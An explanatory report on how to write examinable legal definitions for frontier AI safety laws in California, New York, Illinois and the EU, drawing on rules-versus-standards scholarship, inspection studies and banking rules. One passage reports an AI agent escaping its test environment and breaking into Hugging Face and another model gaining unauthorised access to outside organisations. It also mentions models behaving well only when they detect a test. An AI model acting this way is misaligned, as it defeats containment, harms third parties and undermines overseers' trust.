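# Writing legal definitions for frontier AI safety rules that examiners can apply

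## What a legal definition does and who has to apply it

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and software agents. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed such rules, the European ones as a chapter of the wider AI Act. The duties range from light ones, such as publishing a contact address, to heavier ones, such as reporting a serious incident within 72 hours or following a published safety plan. A duty applies only when the company, its model or an event fits a term in the law, and a legal definition sets what that term covers. The most important terms in the American laws are "frontier model", "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". The closest European term to "frontier model" is "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk".

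### How a definition switches duties on

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shows how definitions determine who has which duties. The law starts with "artificial intelligence model" and narrows it to "foundation model", meaning one with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. It then narrows that to "frontier model" by the amount of computing power used in training. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short transparency report with each new release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its own account of how it manages catastrophic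 risk.

The word "large" also limits the penalty clause, which covers only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident has broken the law, but that clause sets no fine for it. New York and Illinois have the same arrangement.

Leaving a term undefined also causes trouble. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a daily fine for anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without registering. The Act defines frontier models and large frontier developers, but not large frontier models. A court would probably read the phrase as "a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer", but a company fighting the fine could argue for another reading. The drafters could have prevented that argument by defining the term. The Illinois law uses the same phrase, and flaws often spread this way. *Defining Technologies of our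 Time*, a handbook on AI definitions by Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026), found that drafters often reuse definitions wholesale, with little awareness of the assumptions behind them.

A law with vague scope costs companies money even if nobody goes to court. As the Institute for Law and AI explains in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, some companies will do more than the law requires out of caution, while others will mistakenly do too little and lose money as a result.

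### Training, computing power and proxies

Training is the process that produces a model. The developer starts with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and repeatedly runs data through the model, adjusting the weights slightly each time to improve the outputs. The arithmetic this takes is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The three American laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, and the European law presumes high capability from a tenth of that.

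The amount of arithmetic a company does to train a model is a two-step proxy. It stands in for what the model can do, which in turn stands in for how dangerous the model is. The Institute for Law and AI warns that nested proxies of this kind are especially likely to drift from their purpose. This measure is still useful in practice because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can estimate how dangerous the model will be.

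When a proxy drifts, the definition becomes either over-inclusive, covering models that pose no unusual danger, or under-inclusive, missing models that do. A single word can change which error is more likely. A May 2024 version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, covered a model that passed the compute threshold *or* could be expected to perform as well as one that did. The "or" was meant to include capable models that needed little computing. The final version covered a model only if it passed the compute threshold *and* cost more than $100 million to train, which excluded cheaper models no matter how much compute they had used.

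### Statute, regulation and guidance

A definition can sit at three levels, and the level determines who can change it and how fast.

A statutory definition, such as California's compute figure, is part of a law, so only another law can change it. The California Department of Technology must review three of the definitions every year, starting with a report due on 1 January 2027, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

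An agency writes a regulatory definition under a power that a statute gives it. The definition can sharpen or fill in the statutory wording but generally cannot contradict it. Agencies can move faster than legislatures and usually know the subject better, but their rules are easier to challenge in court. The Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended the practice of judges deferring to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Cavello and colleagues argue that Congress can therefore no longer leave definitions to agencies at all. That seems too strong, because a statute can still expressly give an agency power to define a term, and the ruling concerns federal agencies, while most of the American rules discussed here belong to states.

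Guidance is an agency's public statement of how it reads the rules or what it expects companies to file. It does not bind a court, and the agency can rewrite it at any time. New York's statute, for example, requires large developers to submit summaries of their internal risk assessments every three months or on another agreed schedule. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* guide, the regulator's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines.

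Drafters can combine the levels. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, described dangerous models broadly, directed the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions, and set a simple compute threshold to use until those conditions were ready.

The boundaries between levels are not always clear. All three states let a company meet its incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, once the state has designated that rule. California and New York designate rules by regulation. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the state's emergency agency does so by posting on its website, so a posting that looks like guidance changes what counts as compliance.

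### Who applies the terms now

In this report, "examiner" means anyone who officially decides whether a model or event meets a legal definition: a member of a regulator's staff, an enforcement lawyer or an auditor required by law. Examiners differ a good deal between regimes.

| Regime | Start | Who receives reports | Who can punish, and how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General, by lawsuit: up to $1 million per violation |
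| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General, by lawsuit: up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation. DIGIT: $1,000 a day for registration failures |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | Attorney General, by lawsuit: same amounts as New York. Emergency Management Agency: $1,000 a day for registration failures |
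| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 | European AI Office | European AI Office: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In California, the Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send, and only the Attorney General can sue. SB 53 gives neither the power to demand training records or test a model. A developer that blacks out part of a published document must keep the full version for five years, but the Act does not provide for anyone to inspect it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made this its main complaint in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The text of the Act largely supports this argument. The Attorney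 General can use general investigative subpoenas and, in a lawsuit, court-ordered disclosure, but someone has to suspect a problem first.

New York's governor signed one version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten one in March 2026 that brought the thresholds into line with California's, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state also created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which can make rules to implement the Act, including new reporting requirements, and keeps the public list of large frontier developers. Its registration portal is open, and The Paypers reports that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic must use it by 1 January 2027.

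It is less clear whether DIGIT has the staff to do this. It announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, though other staff of the financial regulator were already working on the law. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help it review companies' frameworks. The Attorney General announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November. DIGIT will apply the Act's terms to decide who must register, and the Attorney General will apply the same terms to decide whom to sue. Nothing in the Act requires either to follow the other's interpretation.

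Illinois adds a private examiner through SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year to report on whether it has substantially complied, according to National Law Review's summary of the Act. The engrossed text of the bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gave the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions. The state receives a redacted copy of the report. The auditor, which the developer pays, may therefore see more of the evidence than the officials who can bring a case.

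The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has by far the widest powers to obtain evidence. Gao (2026) lists the Office's powers by article in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai: it can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (92), order corrective measures (93) and fine the provider (101). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also restrict a model's access to the European market. The Office receives tips through an anonymous whistleblower tool and a complaints channel for companies that build on someone else's model. The public's complaints tool does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

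The Office used the information power within its first month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Each request must state its legal basis, the information wanted and a deadline. A company that supplies incorrect or misleading information risks a fine. If the reply is insufficient, the Office can then evaluate the model.

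OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, after a summer in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. More documents may not settle that question, because an examiner can know exactly what happened and still be unsure whether the law's terms cover it.

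### When a definition is examinable

Those difficulties are of different kinds, and a useful standard has to keep them apart. A definition is *examinable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Agreement.** Two competent examiners with the same file reach the same answer.
- **Evidence.** The facts that the answer depends on exist in some record, and the examiner can obtain it.
- **Timing.** The answer is available when the duty begins.

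California's SB 53 addresses the same concerns. When the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it must weigh how complex it is to determine who is covered, whether parties other than the developer can verify the answer, and whether a developer can know it before starting to train or deploy. These factors don't guarantee agreement, since two readers can still disagree about how to apply a simple test.

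A definition can meet all three conditions and still be a bad one. For example, a law that covered every model whose name began with G would be perfectly examinable. The standard covers only whether people can apply a definition, so drafters still have to check for over-inclusion and under-inclusion to judge whether it covers the right things.

The revenue threshold for large frontier developers shows that a definition can meet some of the conditions more easily than others. Two accountants with the same books should agree on whether a group took in more than $500 million, unless they disagree about which companies count as affiliates. The books exist, but DIGIT would have to use its power to ask for more information to obtain them, because the statute requires New York's disclosure statement to list names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not revenue or training compute. Timing is also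 awkward because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, which on 1 January 2027 will have ended the night before. This hardly matters for OpenAI, but a company near the threshold could have to register weeks before its final revenue figure is available.

Drafters can sometimes meet one condition better by meeting another less well. In the California and New York laws, a frontier developer includes a person who has begun training and "intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Those words let the laws cover a developer from the start of training, rather than only after its computing use passes the threshold, which might be months into the run. But coverage then depends on the company's plans, so the examiner needs budgets, chip reservations or internal emails instead of a finished training log.

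## Broad principles or exact rules

Drafters can write the same duty in broad or exact words. Their choice affects how often examiners agree, what evidence examiners need and how soon they can reach a decision. Legal scholars usually call the broad form a standard and the exact form a rule.

### One duty in two forms

Take a duty to protect a frontier model's weights, since anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. As a principle-based rule, it might read:

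> A large frontier developer must take reasonable steps to protect the weights of its frontier models from theft.

As an instrument-style rule, it might read:

> 1. Nobody may copy the complete weights of a frontier model to a computer outside the secure list unless two approving officers have signed the request beforehand.
> 2. The secure list is the list of computers that the developer most recently filed with the regulator. An approving officer is an employee named on that list for this purpose.
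> 3. The developer must record the time, destination and signatures for each copy and keep the record for five years.

Suppose an engineer working through an outage at night copies the weights to an encrypted machine that is in a locked room but not on the secure list. One officer signs before the copy and the other signs the next morning. Under the exact rule, an examiner compares the time of the copy with the times of the signatures and finds a violation. Any other examiner would find the same, and the evidence exists because the rule required the developer to record it. Under the principle, the examiner has to ask how well the encryption and the lock protected the weights, what other developers do in an outage, and whether waiting for the second officer would have done more harm. That could take weeks of interviews and an outside expert, and a second examiner could reasonably reach the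 opposite conclusion.

The exact rule does worse in a different case. Thieves with a stolen password take the weights in small pieces over several months, while the developer ignores warnings from its own security staff. Because no one copies the "complete" weights at any one time, the developer can argue that it followed the rule. Under the principle, ignoring the warnings would almost certainly count as a failure to take reasonable steps.

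### What each form costs

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by who works out what the law requires, and when. With a rule, the legislature or agency does that work once, before anyone acts. With a standard, each company does it when deciding how to act, and an examiner or judge does it again afterwards. Rules therefore usually take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so a rule saves work overall if people will apply it often enough.

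An exact rule is cheaper than a broad principle when *n* × *s* is greater than *D*, where *D* is the extra cost of writing the rule, *s* is the saving each time someone applies it, and *n* is the number of times people apply it before it goes out of date. As a hypothetical example, if the rule on copying weights cost an extra $2 million to write and saved $10,000 in legal and expert time per decision, it would pay for itself after 200 decisions.

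In Kaplow's argument, *n* is the number of decisions a law governs, not the number of companies it covers, so exact rules can suit frontier AI even though the laws cover few companies. A large developer's staff might decide thousands of times a year whether to copy weights, but only once or twice whether a strange test result is serious enough to stop a training run. Kaplow's argument would favour an exact rule for copying weights and a standard for stopping a training run.

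Fast technical change, however, favors broad principles. If an exact rule is out of date in two years, the regulator gets only two years of use from the work of writing it and then has to write another.

The high stakes matter because of the second half of Kaplow's argument, which is that people are more likely to do what the law requires when they can easily find out what that is. Often a court works out the details of a standard only after someone has acted. That is tolerable for ordinary accidents, where the injured person receives damages and the next company learns from the case, but much less so for a catastrophe. With so few companies, courts will also have few cases from which to settle a standard's meaning. High stakes are therefore a reason to settle in advance what the law requires. A statute can do this, and so can an examiner who reviews a developer's security plan before a model's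 release.

Kaplow separates this question of timing from the question of how simple a law should be. A compute threshold, the typical exact rule in this field, depends on a single fact. A rule that used five facts could fit its purpose better and still be fixed in advance, but it would take more work to write and apply.

### Diver's three measures

Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), identifies three qualities that make one wording of a rule better than another. A rule is *transparent* if its words have a well-defined meaning that its audience shares. It is *accessible* if people can apply it to a real situation without too much effort, and *congruent* if following it produces the results the policymaker wanted.

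Diver's example is the retirement of airline pilots. The policymaker wants pilots to stop flying when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of replacing them. Diver offers three wordings:

| Wording | Transparent? | Accessible? | Congruent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may fly after their 60th birthday | Yes | Yes | Poorly: it grounds many safe pilots and may miss some dangerous ones |
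| Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident | No | It looks easy, but judging the risk may take many separate inquiries | Probably, if people read "unreasonable" as the policymaker does |
| Nobody may fly whose age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on fall in the listed combinations | Yes | No | Perhaps |

Attempts to fix one of these wordings tend to recreate the problem in another part of the rule. A policymaker who likes the age limit could exempt fit pilots over 60, but then has to define "fit". "Reasonably healthy" is vague, and a test of lifting 150 pounds and running five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. A policymaker who likes "unreasonable risk" could add a list of factors, such as age, alertness and experience. Diver thinks such lists add little unless the policymaker also states how much each factor counts.

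The EU AI Act contains a list of this kind. The European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, but it must consider seven criteria when it does so. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, these include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data and the number of users. The Act sets no weights for the criteria, so two officials could agree on every fact about a model with few users and excellent test scores and still disagree about whether to designate it.

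Diver also suggests measuring the three qualities by asking a sample of the rule's audience to apply the rule to hypothetical cases. How often people agree with each other measures transparency, how often they agree with the drafter's intended answers measures congruence, and how long they take measures accessibility. Diver calls these expensive proxies, but the experiment would be cheap for frontier AI because the audience is small. A drafter could give ten examiners the same twenty files before the law took effect and see where their answers differ.

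Testing matters because a definition's wording alone can be a misleading guide to whether examiners will agree. Their agreement also depends on how they interpret the words. Diver points out that if everyone in aviation understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", the vague wording would be as transparent as the exact one.

### Thirty-one standards against five hundred

The best-known evidence on that point comes from *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995), which compared nursing home inspections in Australia and the United States. In 1987 Australia had adopted 31 broad standards, such as that staff respect residents' dignity and that the home has a "homelike environment". American regulators tended to split a standard into narrower ones whenever someone complained that it was vague, and by 1986 there were more than 500 federal standards. With state rules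 added, most American inspectors were checking over a thousand. When the Braithwaites began the project, they were embarrassed by the Australian standards because they assumed nobody could apply them consistently.

To test this, the Braithwaites placed an experienced nurse in each of 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria at the same time as the government's team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team could not discuss the standards during the visit. They separately rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required", and the Braithwaites then compared the ratings. For the United States, they relied on earlier studies by other researchers.

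| Study | Homes | Time between inspections | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 50 | None | Same rating in 88% of homes for "homelike environment"; reliability of 0.93 for the total score, where 1 is perfect |
| Wisconsin | 20 | About 30 days on average | Both teams cited 8% of the 437 deficiencies found |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of the deficiencies found |
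| Tennessee | 21 | One day | Second team also cited 25% of the regulations that the first team cited |

The two sets of percentages are far apart, but they can't be compared directly because they measure different things. The Australian figures count every rating, including those where both sides found nothing wrong, while the American figures count only the problems that at least one team cited. In Wisconsin the teams disagreed about roughly 400 deficiencies. If both teams had checked 500 standards in each of 20 homes, that would be about 400 disagreements in 10,000 ratings, or 96% agreement by the Australian method.

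The Braithwaites partly answer this. Australian inspectors failed homes often, with fewer than half the homes meeting 12 of the 31 standards, and the two sides agreed about failures as readily as about passes. Easy passes alone therefore don't explain the Australian result. The difference between the countries is probably real, but we can't tell how large it is from these percentages.

A smaller study, done only in the United States, supports the same conclusion. Researchers in Wisconsin had five two-person teams of nursing-home professionals rate nine homes on only 11 criteria, and the reliability of the ratings was 0.78. Americans could evidently agree about the quality of a home when they had a short list of criteria. Their ratings had little relation to the number of violations that government inspectors had cited.

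The Braithwaites attribute this to how inspectors used the long list. Nobody could keep 500 standards in mind. Inspectors formed a general impression that something was wrong and then searched for a regulation to cite, and how hard they searched depended on how they felt about the home. They also forgot some standards. One team marked every food standard as met because the food problems looked so serious that the team wanted to leave them for a specialist two weeks later. More rules therefore gave inspectors more discretion, since they could choose which to cite. After an inspection, Australian teams could go through the evidence for each of their 31 standards, and they had to explain every rating to the home's managers.

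Managers could also game exact instructions. If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, staff could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number.

The paper concedes that its conclusion "may simply not be true", since all the samples were small and every study had flaws. It also reports that inspectors sometimes agreed because they had not looked very hard. Australian inspectors checked whether residents controlled their own money by asking staff and residents, and they usually reached the same answer. A full audit of the accounts might have found fraud that all of them had missed. American inspectors watched nurses give out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, which the Australian visits did not pick up.

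This last weakness matters most for frontier AI, where the worst problems may be hidden in training records or appear only under unusual tests. Nursing home examiners can also ask residents how they are being treated, while examiners of catastrophic risk are judging something that has not happened yet. The Australian inspectors also had a shared understanding to draw on, and 93% of the country's nursing directors had taken a course on the standards. AI examiners have no such common training. The researchers still suspected serious differences between Australian states, and California, New York and Illinois risk similar differences as they apply nearly identical terms through separate offices.

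The study also can't separate the effect of exact wording from the effect of the number of rules. It is good evidence against adding more rules every time someone complains about vagueness, but only weak evidence against writing one exact definition of "frontier model".

### Starting with principles and adding rules

Frontier AI regulators don't yet have decades of inspections to learn from. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that regulation begin with broad principles and move towards exact rules as knowledge improves. Lawmakers would first require developers to follow high-level principles for safe development and deployment, and would set exact rules only where good ones already exist. Regulators and outside parties would closely watch how developers comply, and governments would urgently build their own expertise.

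The proposal rests on seven assumptions, which the authors set out so that readers can challenge them:

- The risks are poorly understood and changing quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules.
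- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

Some of these arguments have held up better than others. Developers with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue can afford lawyers to deal with uncertainty, though a smaller frontier developer might struggle. The claim that safety practices are new was stronger in 2024 than it is now, at least for routine matters such as who may copy model weights. It is still strong for harder questions, such as how to tell whether a model is behaving well only because it has detected a test.

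The sixth assumption is the most doubtful. Judging whether a company's safety measures are adequate takes a lot of expertise, perhaps as much as writing a rule, and the examiner has to do it again for each company. An office with few technical staff may find it easier to check two signatures than to judge "reasonable steps". If the office can't judge this, the developers in practice decide what the principle means, even though the fourth assumption is that their incentives are wrong.

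This is why the proposal combines principles with close oversight, and lawmakers can't safely adopt one without the other. California has largely adopted principles without the oversight. SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework, a middle form between principle and rule, but gives officials no power to inspect the records behind it. The European AI Office has that power, so the EU is closer to what Schuett and colleagues recommend.

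Principles don't turn into rules by themselves, but they often become detailed as guidance and enforcement decisions accumulate around them, as Julia Black, a legal scholar whose work Schuett and colleagues cite, observed in 2008. Her paper *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* draws on British financial regulation. Companies that are unsure what a principle means may also become more cautious than the regulator intended. The regulator has to punish some companies or nobody will take the principle seriously, but if it punishes honest misreadings, companies will demand exact rules. An AI regulator that begins with principles should therefore expect this detail to build up. If it publishes the detail as it goes, new companies and examiners can find it.

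Schuett and colleagues recommend vague wording only for some parts of a law. They too want developers to know, before a law's duties begin, whether it covers their model, so a duty that applies before training can't sensibly depend on capabilities that may emerge during training. A law can therefore use an exact test for who is covered and a broad principle for what they must do.

### The least precision the law allows

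A broad principle can be too vague to be legally valid. In the United States, constitutional due process requires a law to give people fair notice of what it forbids. Courts can strike down a law as "void for vagueness" if ordinary people would have to guess at its meaning, or if it lets officials enforce it however they like. This doctrine protects what Diver calls transparency.

The Constitution sets a fairly low minimum for how clear business regulations must be. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that economic rules face a less strict vagueness test, partly because businesses can study the law and ask regulators what it means. The Court also tolerated more vagueness where penalties are civil rather than criminal. A frontier developer with a large legal department would probably lose if it argued that "reasonable steps" was too vague to follow.

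A company has a better argument if the regulator changes its interpretation and then applies the new one to old conduct. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out findings against television broadcasters because the regulator had not warned them before the broadcasts that a single swear word or brief nudity could break its indecency rules, but the Court left the broad standard in place. A body such as New York's DIGIT should therefore publish a new reading of a term before anyone enforces it.

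State law can be stricter. Diver cites an Oregon judge who barred a liquor board from refusing licences under a vague "public interest" standard until the board had written rules explaining the standard. In another Oregon case, a dental board could not revoke a licence for "unprofessional conduct" because neither the statute nor any rule had forbidden what the dentist did. Courts can also object to rules that are too rigid. A federal court told the Federal Communications Commission to consider requests to waive its exact rules on radio channels.

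The European Union has a similar principle called legal certainty. Rules must be clear and precise enough for people to foresee their consequences, especially when breaking them can lead to a fine. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court of Justice upheld fines on a consultancy that had helped run price-fixing cartels, although the treaty's ban on cartels did not mention consultants. The court reasoned that a professional firm could have foreseen the risk, if necessary with a lawyer's help. AI developers would face the same reasoning if they challenged a fine from the European AI Office.

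A term can pass these tests and still be one that examiners can't apply consistently. A court asks whether a company had fair warning, and a company can have fair warning that its conduct is risky even when two examiners disagree about whether the company broke the law.

### Defining "unsafe or unsound"

Since 1966, American bank regulators have been able to order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice", a broad term that the statute doesn't define. Some courts have used a description that a senior regulator, John Horne, gave to Congress that year. It covered conduct "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" whose possible consequences included abnormal risk or loss. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, says that it generally favours precision in agency rules and that in the 1970s it urged agencies including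 the bank regulators to spell out their standards.

In October 2025 two of the regulators proposed a definition: the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). After 36 comments they adopted it with some changes, and it took effect on 2 November 2026. Under the final text in the Federal Register (2026), an act, failure to act or practice is unsafe or unsound if it meets both parts of a test:

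1. It is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation.
2. It has materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if continued, is likely to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the fund that insures deposits.

The first part keeps Horne's words. The second is narrower than Horne's, because a possible consequence is no longer enough and the harm must be financial. The final rule defines harm to financial condition as losses or other negative effects on capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. Damage to a bank's reputation doesn't count unless it affects the bank's finances.

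Commenters asked for numbers or lists to define nearly all the other words. They suggested a 51% chance for "likely", a time limit for the harm to occur, a dollar amount or percentage of capital for "material", and a published list of prudent standards. The regulators refused all of these. They argued that a required number would give "a false sense of precision", because examiners would have to base it on subjective assumptions about the future.

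As a result, the definition settles whether bad publicity counts as harm, but not whether a particular loss is large enough. "Likely" is especially hard to apply. The regulators explained that it means more than "speculative or merely possible", but declined to require that harm be more likely than not. An examiner who puts the chance of harm at 30% can't tell from the rule whether that is enough.

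The regulators rely on procedure to limit arbitrary decisions. OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains that examiners must base their findings on "objective facts and sound reasoning" and share that basis with the bank. A bank that disagrees then has something specific to appeal against. Teams in the Australian inspections also had to give reasons for each rating.

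The regulators also proposed applying the definition to individual bankers, but had to drop this because whether harm is "material" depends on the size of the bank. A loan officer at a very large bank could have approved reckless loans without materially harming it, then moved to a small bank and done the same. The final rule applies only to institutions, and the old approach continues for individuals.

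Defining the term also changed how strict the law is. The OCC expects to issue fewer warnings and to save banks more than $100 million a year. Some commenters objected that examiners who had to wait until harm was "likely" would often act too late, and would be unable to act on risks that are improbable but very damaging. The regulators' main answer was a lower level of finding called a "matter requiring attention". An examiner can issue one if harm "could reasonably be expected" under foreseeable conditions, and the bank must then correct the problem. The regulators argue that this standard would have let them act in 2022 on Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to rising interest rates, which helped bring the bank down the next year.

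That objection would be much more serious in frontier AI law. A 1% chance that a model helps someone kill thousands of people is not "likely" in the ordinary sense, but these laws are meant to address such risks. A drafter who borrowed the banking definition would need to lower the required probability as the possible harm grew, or use something like the lower level of finding for the main duty.

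No one knows yet whether the new definition makes bank examiners more consistent. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule, although it has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). American Action Forum's *Bank Supervision* argues that the rule's success will depend on how the agencies implement it. The OCC supervises 986 institutions and the FDIC 2,700, so their examiners will soon have many decisions about "likely" and "material" to compare. Examiners of frontier AI companies will have only a few companies to learn from, so drafters have more reason to supply worked examples from the start.

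## Tests based on training compute

A compute threshold should be much easier to apply than a word like "likely". The examiner adds up the arithmetic operations used to train a model and compares the total with a number in the law. The comparison is easy, but the total is harder to work out because it depends on what counts as training, which most of the laws do little to define.

### The thresholds

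The European Union has two thresholds. The lower one helps to decide whether a model is a general-purpose AI model, a status that brings basic duties such as documentation and a copyright policy. Under the AI Act's definition, the model must be general enough to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Many companies would struggle to check that, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler indicator. The Commission expects a model to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

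The indicator can be wrong in either direction, and the Commission then goes by what the model can do. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech meets the indicator but falls outside the category if it can do only that, while a broadly capable model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still belongs in it. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

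The consultation draft proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because several of the smaller models it had looked at were research projects by universities and non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover. The guidelines on general-purpose AI are dated 18 July 2025, as is the European Commission's announcement, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Mayer Brown (2026) dates them to 18 July 2026, which is probably a mistake, since there is no sign of a revision a year later.

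The higher European threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this is among the most capable, and so carries systemic risk, unless the company shows otherwise.

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" (AGORA's copy of the California law; New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026; the Illinois General Assembly's text). New York's original law also required that the computing cost more than $100 million. The amended version dropped this condition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

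South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also uses 10^26 as one of several conditions. According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, the draft decree imposed safety duties on an AI system if its training took at least 10^26 FLOP and it met criteria that the minister publishes. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights among the criteria. A Korean examiner can therefore use training records alone to find that the duties don't apply to a system, but must check the other criteria to find that they do.

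| Regime | Compute test | What passing it means | Can other facts change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10^23, plus a listed type of output | The model is probably general-purpose | Yes, in both directions |
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10^25 | The law presumes systemic risk | Yes: the company can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold |
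| California, New York, Illinois | More than 10^26 | A foundation model is a frontier model | No |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 | The system meets one of several conditions | Yes, but only to exclude a system |

All these figures are totals for the whole of training, but people often mistake them for speeds because "FLOPS" with a capital S usually means operations per second. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* makes this mistake, giving the Korean threshold as 10^26 operations per second. A cluster of 20,000 modern chips peaks at about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, one five-millionth of that speed. A plain-text copy of the Illinois Act contains a different error because it loses the superscript and gives the threshold as 1026 operations. A drafter can prevent both errors by writing "a total of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) over the whole of training".

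### Rebutting the European presumption

The EU's extra duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The 10^25 threshold stands in for that judgment. Under the Commission's guidelines, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Before the main training run starts, the developer estimates the total compute it will use.
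2. If the estimate is above 10^25, the developer notifies the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. If it is below, the developer keeps tracking the total throughout the model's life and notifies the Commission if the total passes 10^25 or is going to.
3. The notification gives the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the developer estimated it.
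4. The developer may attach arguments that this model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. These should include test results or forecasts of them. The Commission also strongly advises including details such as the model's design, training data and expected use of tools.
5. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments and gives reasons. Before a rejection, the developer sees a draft and can respond.

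The developer has to prove its case, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question. It can't rely on its safeguards. If a model could help someone build a weapon but refuses to, the European Commission still treats it as a model with systemic risk, because the refusals are part of how the developer manages that risk. The Commission's question-and-answer page allows a developer to argue that a highly capable model presents no systemic risk for some other reason, but gives no example of an argument that would succeed.

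A developer must comply with the duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it tells the developer so. If it rejects them, the duties have applied since the model first met the condition. A developer whose arguments were accepted must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

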